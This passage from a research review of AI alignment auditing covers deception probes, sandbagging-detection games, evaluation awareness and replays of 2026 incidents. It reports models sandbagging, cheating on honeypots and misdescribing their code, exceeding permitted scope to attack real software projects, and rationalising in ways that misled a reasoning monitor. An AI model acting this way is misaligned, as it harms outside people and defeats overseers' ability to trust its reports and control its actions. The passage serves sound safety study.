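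Black-box methods had done better in an easier trial game. In 40 person-hours, the auditors caught one of two sandbagging models, became moderately suspicious of the other, and accused none of the benign ones. The two games covered ten models and a single team, so Taylor and colleagues do not claim to have measured any method's general success rate.

### The accuracy of deception probes

A deception probe reads a model's activations to distinguish honest from dishonest text. Researchers usually report its accuracy as AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen deceptive response scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. Seth and Sankarapu cite probes that reached AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999 and caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

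Even this false-positive rate can be too high. Suppose one response in 10,000 is deceptive. Among a million responses, such a probe would catch at least 95 of the 100 deceptive ones, but it would also flag about 10,000 honest ones, so only about 1% of the flagged responses would be deceptive.

A high AUROC can also accompany a low detection rate, because AUROC averages over all possible thresholds and an auditor has to choose one. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested a probe for falsification by AI agents and found an AUROC of 0.979. The probe caught 56.8% of the agent runs that contained falsification when the threshold was set to flag 2% of neutral turns, and 18.9% when it was set to flag 1%.

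This probe read the activations of GLM-4.7-Flash while that model processed records of actions by Google's Gemini, the model under suspicion, so it needed no access to Gemini's weights. Its accuracy shows how well another model can recognise falsification from the record, but is not evidence about what was happening inside Gemini.

In the UK game, probes were arguably the best tool the auditors had before they could fine-tune the models. The auditors trained them on simple true and false statements that a model had processed under instructions to be honest or dishonest. The probes correctly gave Cedar high scores on many tests. They failed on Oak, giving it no higher scores when it underperformed than when it had its password. They also reacted to double negatives, one of the misleading habits. The auditors could not tell how far to trust the probes and mostly disregarded their results, including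 the correct warning about Cedar.

### The problem of validating a detector

To measure how well a probe detects deception, researchers need examples they know to be deceptive or honest. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack such examples for the most dangerous kind of deception, in which a model tries to cause a false belief to achieve something. Labelling a response as deceptive in this sense requires knowing what the model believes and wants, which the probe was supposed to help find out.

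Smith and colleagues describe three ways in which labels can go wrong:

- The behaviour may be a reflex. A model trained to give wrong answers to users named Alice need not be trying to make Alice believe anything.
- The model may be playing a part. Researchers often get deceptive text by placing a model in a fictional scenario, and it may treat this as an instruction to act.
- The prompt may have changed what the model believes. A statement that contradicts its answer elsewhere could then be sincere.

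Further experiments can distinguish some of these cases. A dog that whines at the door and then goes out to play may be deceiving its owner, or it may only have learned that whining opens the door. If it whines in the same way when the owner is plainly sceptical, the second explanation is more likely. Researchers can similarly change what a language model believes about its listener and see whether its false statements change too, but this means relying on black-box experiments to check a white-box tool.

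Smith and colleagues consider several ways around the labelling problem and expect none to be enough on its own. Looking for statements that the model believes to be false removes the need to establish intent, but researchers must still establish what the model believes. Written reasoning can supply sound labels for current models, though perhaps not for future ones. Planted behaviours have the same labelling problem, because the researchers know what they trained Cedar to do but not whether it has anything like an intention to mislead.

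A probe trained on simple lies may also recognise strategic ones, since machine-learning systems often generalise in this way. The probes' success on Cedar is encouraging because their training examples had nothing to do with sandbagging. Confirming that they detect strategic deception would still require examples of it. An auditor who wants to find hidden underperformance, however, can test a probe on known cases of underperformance, whatever the cause.

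### How planting a behaviour distorts the test

Planted behaviours can be unusually easy to find. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) showed that training a model on one narrow subject changes its activations in ways that reveal the subject, even on unrelated text. Cywiński and colleagues had the same problem in an earlier version of their study, where white-box tools were unrealistically good at finding the secret word. The advantage disappeared after the researchers mixed at least ten times as many unrelated examples into the training data.

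Black-box tools can also benefit from the way a behaviour was planted. In AuditBench, text completion with a helper succeeded in 86.6% of audits of models that had learned from documents and been given the weaker training against confessing. Giving such a model raw text to continue prompts it to produce the same kind of text that planted the behaviour. Similarly, user sampling reproduced the invented Anthropic employees from the training conversations. A trait that arose gradually over long training might not be tied to any such format.

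In other cases, the way the behaviour is planted puts auditors at a disadvantage. *Pando* (2026) trained models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, by applying a hidden rule to ten listed facts. An auditor must then predict the model's decisions in new cases. Wang and colleagues found that some of the released models had become so prone to one-word answers that they gave no reasons when asked. Questioning therefore looks less useful here than it would be with a model that can still hold a conversation.

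*Pando* defends artificial tests of this kind by arguing that methods which struggle in a simple, controlled setting are unlikely to succeed at the harder task of auditing real models. This argument supports negative results better than positive ones, but it fails when the training used to plant the behaviour caused the difficulty.

The choice of training method can change which tools appear to work. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) planted three harmless quirks in a small language model, using up to seven training methods for each, and found that the results of interpretability tools depended strongly on the method. When Wang and colleagues re-examined 19 of these models, the logit lens revealed more about the quirk in models that had kept more of their general knowledge (correlation 0.76). In their own medical models, a similar tool revealed more about the racial bias in models that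 had kept more medical knowledge, but less about the gender bias in models that had kept more of their conversational ability. Wang and colleagues recommend training methods that change the rest of the model as little as possible, but they have not shown that such changes cause the differences between tools.

Planted behaviours may also be harder to find than natural ones. Taylor and colleagues trained their models directly to underperform, so the models could do so without reasoning about it in writing. A model that came to underperform through its own reasoning might leave a plan in its chain of thought. But it might also adapt to the auditors' methods, which Cedar and Oak could not do.

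### Behaviours that nobody planted

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested white-box tools on behaviours that arose in ordinary training. They ran language models on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real users. Another model flagged anything unexpected and investigated the cause by editing the prompt.

In one case, the model Gemma described a short piece of code that picks a random number. With the inputs 10 and 2, the code returns a number from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 attempts. The inputs were named "max" and "min", and when the investigator renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30 attempts. Gemma had apparently relied on the names instead of working through the arithmetic.

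Karvonen and colleagues then asked a separate model, Claude Opus 4.8, to predict whether particular edits would change a behaviour. They gave it the conversation and, in some trials, access to an activation oracle, a sparse autoencoder or a tool that describes activations in plain language. All three tools had helped auditors find planted behaviours, but none improved these predictions. The result was the same when other models made the predictions and after an automated search for better ways to use the tools.

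Karvonen and colleagues' explanation fits the concerns about planting. A planted secret shows up in the activations as a concept that appears nowhere in the prompt, so an auditor can look for concepts that don't belong. But the cause of a natural behaviour is often in the prompt, such as the word "max". The tools usually detected both the cause and the behaviour but not the connection between them. The description-writing tool's output included such a connection for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

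This is evidence against one use of white-box tools, not against white-box access in general. The predictor could read activations but not alter them, because altering them would come close to running the experiment it was supposed to predict. The study also chose behaviours that prompt edits could explain, so black-box experiments had already succeeded on all of them. White-box tools would be most valuable where no such experiment exists, for example to find out whether a model behaved well because it silently recognised a test. Karvonen and colleagues regard the tools' failure on the easier cases as a bad sign for these harder ones.

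Supporters of these tools sometimes reply that they are mainly useful for suggesting explanations, which people can then check in other ways. Karvonen and colleagues looked at four published cases of this and found that Claude Opus could guess each explanation from a description of the behaviour alone. A better example comes from AuditBench, where a sparse autoencoder led auditors to the hidden opposition to AI regulation, although black-box tools did so more often.

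### Whether interpretability can find deceptive AI

Many researchers still look to white-box methods for protection against the most capable systems. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues that people can discover a jailbreak, a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards, only by trying it. He says that looking inside the model might let them block all jailbreaks systematically and find out what dangerous knowledge it has. Others add that a deceptive AI can easily say what people want to hear, but that faking its internal processing would be much harder.

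Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, once accepted this reasoning but rejects it in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025). He thinks it holds black-box methods to a standard that white-box methods don't meet either. Networks represent more features than they have neurons, so the features overlap, and the tools for separating them introduce errors. He expects neither approach to give highly reliable protection against a superintelligent system, meaning something like a 99.9% chance of preventing a catastrophe. He is less sure what would happen if large numbers of AI systems worked on the problem.

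Nanda still wants to use white-box methods. He told 80,000 Hours that he had become a "big convert to probes" because they are simple and work. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), he wrote that his team had stopped trying to understand models completely and now prefers work it can test on measurable tasks.

A commenter on Nanda's post suggested a way to rule out a deceptive mechanism. If researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and leave out whatever might be hiding in the rest. Another commenter replied that existing explanations cover perhaps 20% to 50% of the small pieces of a model that they address. The proposal would remove the need to find the hidden mechanism, but nobody has come close to understanding a model that well.

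Another commenter doubted that experiments with planted behaviours give a fair comparison. Companies put much more effort into how a released model talks than researchers put into a test model, so prefilling and direct questions may work less well on real products. In that case, the activations might be the more reliable source. An AI control researcher replied that people who design control methods usually assume that none of these techniques works, and instead limit what an AI system can do.

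Nanda proposes combining many imperfect methods whose errors differ. AuditBench gives some idea of how this works, because in some audits Claude Haiku 4.5 could both chat with the target and read summaries of the target's conversations with Petri, an automated testing program. With the summaries, it succeeded in 41 of 64 audits of models that agree with users even when the users are wrong, compared with 17 when it could only chat. But it recognised a planted concern for animal welfare in only 37 of 64 audits, down from 60, because it spent less effort on its own questions. Its overall success rate fell from 35.5% to 30.9%.

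## Evidence from released models

Researchers who plant a behaviour in a model know what an audit should find. Nobody knows this in advance for a released model, so researchers have to use its reasoning, its reactions to altered inputs and its known failures to infer whether it behaves differently outside tests. *Investigating models for misalignment*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), calls such testing nascent. Unlike a test of ability, which only has to show what a model can do, a test of alignment has to show whether the model will misbehave.

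### How often models suspect a test

Evaluation awareness can show up in a model's written reasoning, in its answers to later questions or only in its activations, and the measured rate depends heavily on which of these researchers check. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), a study for AISI, tested eight models in 100 simulated cybersecurity scenarios. In only 2% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 considered in its reasoning that it might be in an alignment test. When the researchers asked it afterwards what the task was for, 45% of its answers named alignment testing as at least part of the purpose. The 45% figure doesn't show that the model suspected a test during the task, because the question may have prompted it to guess. The 2% figure may be too low, because models don't write down everything that affects their behaviour.

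Newer models consider this possibility far more often. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

Anthropic also looked for awareness of being tested in the model's activations and published the results in its system card, the developer's description of a model and its test results. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, explains the method. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript of an automated audit, and a judge model then scores the evidence from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the activations connect the model's suspicion of a test to a concrete choice it made. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for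 Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

The figures of 96% and 43% for Mythos 5.2 are compatible because AISI and Anthropic used different tests and different criteria. AISI counted every case in which the model considered the possibility, while Anthropic required evidence that the suspicion had shaped a choice.

A model can also believe it is in a simulation without suspecting an alignment test. Järviniemi and colleagues distinguish these beliefs because they distort results in opposite directions. A model may do things to simulated targets that it would not do to real people, which exaggerates the danger, while suspecting an alignment test may make it behave better than usual, which understates the danger. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that the results of its actions were fabricated, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and under 10% for each of the other models.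 The researchers excluded GPT-6 Astra from some experiments for this reason.

### Whether suspicion changes behaviour

A model's suspicion that it is being tested makes the test misleading only if the model would have behaved differently without that suspicion. The LessWrong post criticises the Mythos 5.2 system card for giving little or no estimate of the direction or size of this effect. The judge's score implies a link between suspicion and a choice, but it is based on an interpretation of activations. Only rerunning the test without the suspicion could show what the model would otherwise have done.

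In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) studied agents that meet a warning, restriction or obstacle in the middle of a long task. They compared the agents' decisions in safety tests with comparable decisions in actual use. All six models did worse in the tests, whereas the usual fear is that models will behave better when tested.

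Hsu and Arnesen then varied what they told the agents about the test. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but naming the test's objective shifted the results substantially, in one direction when the objective was correct and in the opposite direction when it was incorrect. The gap between tests and use was also largest for the models that most often named a wrong objective in their reasoning. For example, an agent that mistakes a safety test for a test of persistence might ignore a warning that it would heed when working for a customer.

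*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment that found a gap in the more worrying direction. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs on a honeypot, a task that tempts a model to cheat. When one added line stated that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour, it cheated in 7%. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. This result also fits Hsu and Arnesen's, because the line indicates that the test is about behaviour, not just that there is a test.

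The author calls the experiment, which took a couple of days and used a single environment, very tentative. A wider set of honeypots gave similar reason for caution. Fable 5.2 cheated in only about 10% of runs on average, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5, the next most honest model. But closer inspection showed that Fable 5.2 had sometimes claimed its solutions used different numbers from those in its code. It also cheated on an ordinary programming task with exploitable flaws. The author concluded that Fable 5.2 lies and exploits weak graders about as often as Opus 5.5 does, and that the dramatic improvement was limited to certain distinguishable cases.

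Deckenbach and colleagues (2026), cited by Großmann, fine-tuned models on texts describing how evaluations work. The models then refused harmful prompts more often on safety benchmarks. This suggests that knowledge of testing can inflate measured safety, although such texts might also make a model more cautious outside tests too.

Current models therefore do behave differently when tested than in actual use, as theory allows. The direction of the difference depends on the model and on what it infers the test is measuring, so auditors cannot correct their results by subtracting a fixed amount.

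### What tests had missed before the 2026 incidents

In 2026, several models acted on real outside systems during tests of their cybersecurity skills. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic examines four incidents, covering seven test runs by four Claude models. The instructions stated that there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open. In a separate test in July, UK AISI had deliberately allowed internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of the 43 runs. In the worst case, it tried to get malicious code accepted into a stranger's software project. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

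Testers usually worry that a simulation will not show how a model treats real people. These incidents presented the opposite problem, since the targets were real but the models often wrote that the targets were simulated.

Anthropic identifies two kinds of misbehaviour in the incidents: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing, and recklessness in pursuit of a task. Its earlier tests had revealed both kinds, and it had already published milder examples. Claude Fable 5 had rationalised price-fixing in a business simulation after describing the practice as unethical, and Claude Mythos Preview had searched for users' credentials. But Anthropic's audits before release did not reveal misalignment as severe as that in the incidents.

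One reason is that Anthropic had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no intended solution within the permitted scope. Nobody had hidden this trigger, and a tester could have thought of it, just as developers of a self-driving car could have thought to test it in snow. Anthropic has since added such an exercise and expects that other gaps remain. UK AISI reports that a model also showed extreme behaviour in a cybersecurity test that a configuration error had made unsolvable. The model went outside the institute's systems to try to reach the test's own infrastructure, and set off a security alert.

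Time is another constraint. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview a 24-hour alignment review before agents based on the model went into wider internal use. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that the most concerning behaviours emerged only afterwards, in monitored internal use. Each run in Anthropic's four incidents involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, so a one-day review can cover few tasks of that length from start to finish.

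### Replaying the incidents

To find out what had influenced the models, AISI and Anthropic restarted them partway through the recorded incidents with altered information. Another model simulated the responses of outside systems, so nothing reached the internet. The method works without access to the weights, but the investigators needed the full transcripts, including the models' reasoning.

Järviniemi and colleagues edited a summary of earlier work that Mythos 5 used to continue its task. They added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the software project's maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked directly, that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. But it continued the attack in every observed run, even with all 16 edits. When the researchers also added a section explicitly telling it not to attack, it still attacked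 in 3 of 25 runs.

Anthropic found a similar split between what the model wrote and how it acted in its own Mythos 5 incident. In replays of one decision point, stronger evidence that the environment was real raised the share in which the model wrote that its target might be real. That share rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which the model acted outside its permitted environment stayed at about 45%. Only an unambiguous statement that the system was live on the public internet stopped the model from taking the original harmful route, and in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated alternative.

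The position of an instruction also mattered. A reminder that only the named systems were in scope stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays when it was the last thing the model had read, but in 40% when three of the model's own turns came between the reminder and the decision. A short safety test that puts the rule directly before the decision could therefore make a model look far safer than it would be in a long task. The effect of position may also help explain why an instruction inside AISI's summary did not always work.

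Questioning a model is an equally poor substitute for watching it act. Six of the seven models in AISI's replays frequently continued the attack in situations where, when asked, they answered that it would harm real people. The size of this gap between answers and actions depended on the wording of the question, and the gap was clear in only three models when the researchers asked just whether the maintainer was real. Brown and colleagues proved that certain preference tests are sufficient for rational robots, but those tests assume that a system's answers reflect the values it acts on, which was not the case in these replays.

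Answers also depended on their apparent audience. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers to Anthropic's ordinary follow-up questions, but in 27% when the question described the answer as a private note.

Even good behaviour in the original record was weak evidence. In one of Anthropic's incidents, an unreleased research model recognised the name of a real company, declared it out of scope and stopped. When the investigators replayed the task from that point, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of runs. A reader of only the original run might have concluded that the model reliably stops once it recognises a real target.

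The investigations also changed Anthropic's reading of the events. In July, the company had described them as closer to operational failures, because the models regularly described the internet as a simulation in their reasoning. By September, it regretted drawing such strong conclusions about what the models believed from what they wrote. Separate copies of Mythos 5, shown each piece of evidence from the incident on its own, judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled evidence as real after only 1% of its actions. UK AISI had been more cautious in the first report on its own incident, writing that it could not yet be certain when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world.

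Järviniemi and colleagues describe what Mythos 5 did as a form of motivated reasoning. They list 15 clearly invalid arguments that appeared in models' answers about the maintainer. In one, Mythos 5 inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent from a file that would fit a human programmer who uses AI tools equally well. All the invalid arguments favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, and Mythos 5 used them more often than less capable models from the same company, so lack of ability doesn't explain them. The researchers suspect that training that favours finishing tasks caused this reasoning, but they call their evidence indirect.

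### Why newer models did better

AISI used 100 simulated scenarios to test whether the behaviour went beyond one incident. Each scenario gave a model a permitted target and a record of failed attempts to reach it. The table shows how often each model went as far as trying to deliver malicious code to an outsider and, when it did not, the main reason stated in its written reasoning.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main stated reason for not doing so |
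|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |

The two models at 0% gave different reasons for the same result. GPT-5.5 mostly wrote that the attack would not work, so its 0% may reflect a lack of skill or opportunity. A tester who saw only the outcomes would rate both models the same. Even the reasons are uncertain evidence, since they come from the models themselves.

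Anthropic's models improved greatly after Mythos 5, but they became much more likely to recognise the purpose of the test, so Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot confidently credit the improvement to better alignment. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether training or awareness of the test explains the improvement.

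In Anthropic's September assessment, adding more alignment exercises to a model's training reduced biased reasoning on an evaluation that the company had kept separate from training. This is better evidence that training helped than the fall in misbehaviour alone, because the researchers changed the training and saw the effect. But the model might still have recognised that the separate evaluation was a test.

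The size of the improvement also depends on who measured it. In Anthropic's simulated version of its own incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. In AISI's scenarios, the two newer models reached the final stage in 1% of runs or fewer. The scenarios and definitions differed, so both figures could be correct, but neither is a general failure rate for the models. Anthropic adds that the newer models took harmful actions only after stating that their environment was simulated. They were right, which makes it hard to predict what they would do to a real target.

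### What activations added

With white-box access, developers can investigate these ambiguities by reading a model's activations for beliefs that don't appear in its output, or by altering the activations to see whether its behaviour changes.

To read models' activations when investigating its incidents, Anthropic mainly used two tools. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes a model's activations in ordinary language. The T-lens measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation that comes before a given word. If both tools indicated the same idea, the investigators took this as meaningful evidence that the model was representing it.

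Mythos 5 described its environment as simulated at 234 of its actions. At 44 of these (19%), the NLA descriptions indicated that the environment was real, although nothing in the surrounding text did. The T-lens found signs of words such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6% of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2% in similar control text. Both results suggest that the model had doubts it did not write down, but Anthropic calls them only weakly suggestive and inconclusive on their own, partly because NLAs can produce unfounded descriptions.

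The investigators also looked for signs of rationalisation when Mythos 5 answered that its actions were harmless, and found stable signs in 103 of 2,430 answers (4%). But the model was writing an argument for continuing, so a description such as "building a justification for continuing" may just summarise the text rather than indicate rationalisation.

A comparison group can help exclude that kind of explanation. The unreleased research model often said that it would not proceed against real targets and then carried on. The investigators found stable signs of rationalisation in 10 of 210 such answers, and no reliable sign when the model accepted that its targets were real and stopped. However, the comparison is weak if the second group was small. If that group consisted of the 15 remaining answers to the same question, a tool with a 5% chance of flagging any answer in either group would have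 flagged none of the 15 about half the time.

In this investigation, the activations supported a conclusion that the replays had already made likely. Anthropic says it trusts the models' written reasoning and answers to questions more than its replays or interpretability tools, because researchers have the most experience interpreting text. This ranking is odd, given that the investigation found the text to be biased, and it shows how immature the other methods are.

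NLAs have been more useful elsewhere. Anthropic reports that when Mythos Preview cheated on a training task, NLAs showed that it was internally considering how to avoid detection. NLAs also helped researchers find out why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in other languages. The descriptions led the researchers to particular training data, which they could examine without the tool.

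Altering a model's activations could test directly whether it behaves well because it suspects a test. Researchers find a pattern of activations that accompanies this suspicion, suppress it, run the test again and compare the results with those from suppressing an unrelated pattern. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 described an experiment of this kind in which misbehaviour increased in some cases. This is stronger evidence than only reading the activations, because it shows what happens when the suspicion weakens. But suppression may be incomplete or may disturb other parts of the model's reasoning, and the model is still in a test environment. If misbehaviour does not increase, the researchers may have suppressed the wrong pattern.

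### Interpretability in monitors

Developers now use activations to monitor models while they work, as well as to investigate them afterwards. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a layered system for internal use. Probes on activations form the first layer, followed by a model that reviews the agent's work, an investigative agent, a further automated investigation and finally human responders. A probe's false alarms matter less in this system than they would if the probe gave the final verdict, because later layers can dismiss them. Its misses are harder to correct if the later layers receive only what the probe has flagged.

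Anthropic's assessment shows why a monitor that reads only text may be insufficient. When the company ran several monitors on its recorded incidents, those designed to block dangerous actions as they happened reliably caught the behaviour. A monitor that read the models' reasoning afterwards caught the other incidents but would have missed the one involving Mythos 5, because the model's arguments led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated and the actions as harmless.

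Such monitoring may become harder. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) tracks the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving agent in AISI's tests before release. It reports that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than the researchers expected.

Even a dependable monitor would not verify a model, because its job is to catch misbehaviour in time to prevent harm.

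### Failures that nobody noticed

Observing a model reveals only the failures that somebody finds. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts for incidents and found three. It overlooked a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access, so it missed a fourth incident, from January. The company came across that incident in August while collecting material for outside investigators.

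Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access selected 9.2 million, about 2%, for Claude to review. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar severity. This is reassuring, but four cases are too few to estimate how many incidents the search would miss. A search that missed half of all such incidents would still find all four about one time in 16. The known cases may also be easier to find than any that remain, since people had already found them once. The search would also have missed misbehaviour that left no sign of internet access.

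UK AISI tested its monitor for cheating on examples that people had identified by hand, but it still describes the monitor's counts as lower bounds. Such examples can show how often the monitor misses the kinds of cheating that people recognise, but not how often it misses kinds that nobody has thought of.

The same limitation affects the choice of tests. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) presents fixed test sets as a way to measure known risks, and adds monitoring and adversarial audits to look beyond them. After the incidents, Anthropic could write a test for an exercise with no permitted solution because it knew that such exercises had gone wrong. If the models' actions had affected nobody and left no trace in the searches, Anthropic's tests would probably still lack such an exercise, and Mythos 5's record would look better than it does.

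## What access auditors and regulators have

An auditor can train a probe, fine-tune a model or search its training data only if the developer or the law allows it. When Casper and colleagues argued for deeper access in 2024, outside auditors of leading models could rarely do any of these things. By December 2026, some evaluators were working inside AI companies, and the European Commission could demand access to models. But much of what these outsiders learn stays secret, so others have difficulty checking their conclusions.

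### What an auditor gains from weights and documents

An auditor with a model's weights can calculate which changes to a prompt would make a harmful answer more likely, while one with black-box access has to guess or estimate this from many queries. Casper and colleagues point out that researchers developed several of the most effective attacks on other models, whose weights were public, and then found that they also worked on GPT-4 and Claude 2. Black-box testers can borrow attacks this way, but only for weaknesses that both models share.

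White-box access also allows attacks on a model's activations. Unlike words, activations can be changed by tiny amounts, so an auditor can follow the gradient towards a failure. Withstanding such attacks is stronger evidence that a model won't fail than withstanding a list of prompts, because the altered activations can have the same effect as prompts nobody has thought of. However, an attack may succeed with activations that no real prompt could cause.

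A third advantage is that auditors can test the parts of a system separately. If a chatbot refuses a request, a black-box tester may not know whether the model refused or a filter blocked the request first. The difference matters if an attacker can get around the filter.

Casper and colleagues also hope that auditors can use a model's internals to show that something is absent. Their example is a model that might flatter users by adapting to their politics. If no classifier could tell from the activations whether a user had said she was liberal or conservative, the model would be unlikely to treat the two differently. In practice, classifiers would seldom have nothing to find, because a model that can answer "What did I say about my politics?" must represent the answer somewhere. Even if a classifier failed, it might just be too weak to detect the information.

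Auditors with a developer's documents can see what it has already tested and look elsewhere. Those with the training data can trace a fault to its source. Audits of widely used public datasets found hateful and child-abuse material that others had overlooked. Records of internal tests also show how a developer responded to bad results, which auditors cannot learn by querying the model.

Experiments with planted behaviours have since given mixed support to the argument for white-box access. Reading activations often helped less than well-designed prompts, but fine-tuning exposed a sandbagging model that the auditors had missed. Casper and colleagues say deeper access is necessary for a rigorous audit but not sufficient.

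### Protecting the weights during an audit

Developers object to giving auditors more than black-box access mainly because auditors might leak the weights or trade secrets. Casper and colleagues answer that auditors could send their analyses to the developer's servers through a programming interface, or write tests on a mock model and have the developer run them on the real one.

Such an interface is hard to design because results that look harmless can reveal weights. For example, an auditor who sees that a neuron's activation is 2 and that its product with a weight is 6 can work out that the weight is 3. Casper and colleagues therefore suggest a procedure for settling disputes over particular requests.

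Auditors who need unrestricted access could work in a secure room at the company. The International Atomic Energy Agency already sends inspectors to nuclear sites, and financial auditors handle confidential records under contracts and laws that punish misuse. Casper and colleagues add that employees may be a greater risk than auditors, since rival companies regularly try to recruit them.

They expected developers to keep access limited unless the law required more, because an audit can expose poor performance or create legal liability. Since then, developers' voluntary practice has changed more than the law.

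### What the law requires

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the market, and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*, 2026). Article 92 of the EU's AI Act lets the Commission evaluate a model when the company's documents are not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate risks on a European scale. The Commission can also appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation.

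Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission request access to a model through programming interfaces or other appropriate technical means, including source code. It does not mention weights, though the wording seems broad enough to include them, which a company could dispute. Source code alone would be of limited use, since it describes how a network's layers fit together but does not include the weights that determine its behaviour. A company that refuses access risks a fine. Officials must protect trade secrets, so the public may learn the Commission's conclusion without seeing all the evidence.

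California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, does not require developers to let outsiders test their models. Large developers must publish a safety framework and, with each new leading model, a report summarising their assessment of catastrophic risks and any part outside evaluators played in it. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days and send it summaries of the risks from using models internally. Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets or security. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

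### Claims and evidence in 21 instruments

Seth and Sankarapu compare the access such rules presuppose with the access verifiers have. Their list of 21 instruments includes laws, voluntary codes, companies' own frameworks and SB 1047, a stricter Californian bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. They rank access on a scale that runs from behavioural testing through documents, partial internal access and full white-box access to inspection by the state.

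For each instrument, they judge what access its accepted evidence assumes and compare it with the highest level routinely available in 2024 and 2025 to four evaluators (UK AISI, METR, Apollo Research and FAR.AI). They rate the instrument green if that access is sufficient, amber if a special arrangement could provide the missing access, and red if evaluators do not have the necessary access on any large scale.

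Sixteen instruments are rated amber and three are rated red: SB 53, SB 1047 and the EU's rules for high-risk systems. Singapore's testing scheme, AI Verify, is rated partly green because it mostly covers properties that behavioural tests can measure, such as bias and resistance to specified disturbances. A United Nations resolution has no rating. Seth and Sankarapu examine some of the instruments most closely and conclude that none of these matches its claims to the access that verifiers have.

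However, the ratings do not follow the stated rule. Nine instruments accept behavioural evidence alone, which all four evaluators can produce, so all nine should be green under the rule. Seth and Sankarapu rate eight of them amber. They also rate SB 53 red, although it accepts behavioural tests and documents, which evaluators could already obtain. Their reason is that such evidence cannot show that a model has no hidden objectives. Giving evaluators more access would not close this gap between the evidence and the claim while the law continued to accept the weaker evidence.

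The claims are also partly Seth and Sankarapu's own interpretation. SB 53 requires developers to describe how they assessed catastrophic risks, but not to prove that a model has no hidden objectives. Seth and Sankarapu treat the absence of hidden objectives as an assumption these descriptions need in order to be meaningful.

Their analysis also has smaller problems. They checked only four of the 21 rows against the original legal text. They mention four red rows although their table has three, and they wrongly state that SB 53 has no civil penalties. Both work at Lexsi Labs, a company in the field. They acknowledge that the coding depends on judgement and invite others to repeat it. The errors do not undermine their main recommendation that a law should distinguish claims that behavioural tests can support from claims that a hidden property is absent.

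### Evaluators inside the companies

Evaluators' access has grown since the period Seth and Sankarapu studied. In October 2025, the nonprofit METR used internal documents, written answers and interviews with employees to review an Anthropic risk report. Several companies shared models and information for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assesses whether AI agents inside the companies could start operating without permission. That depends on the companies' safeguards as well as on the models.

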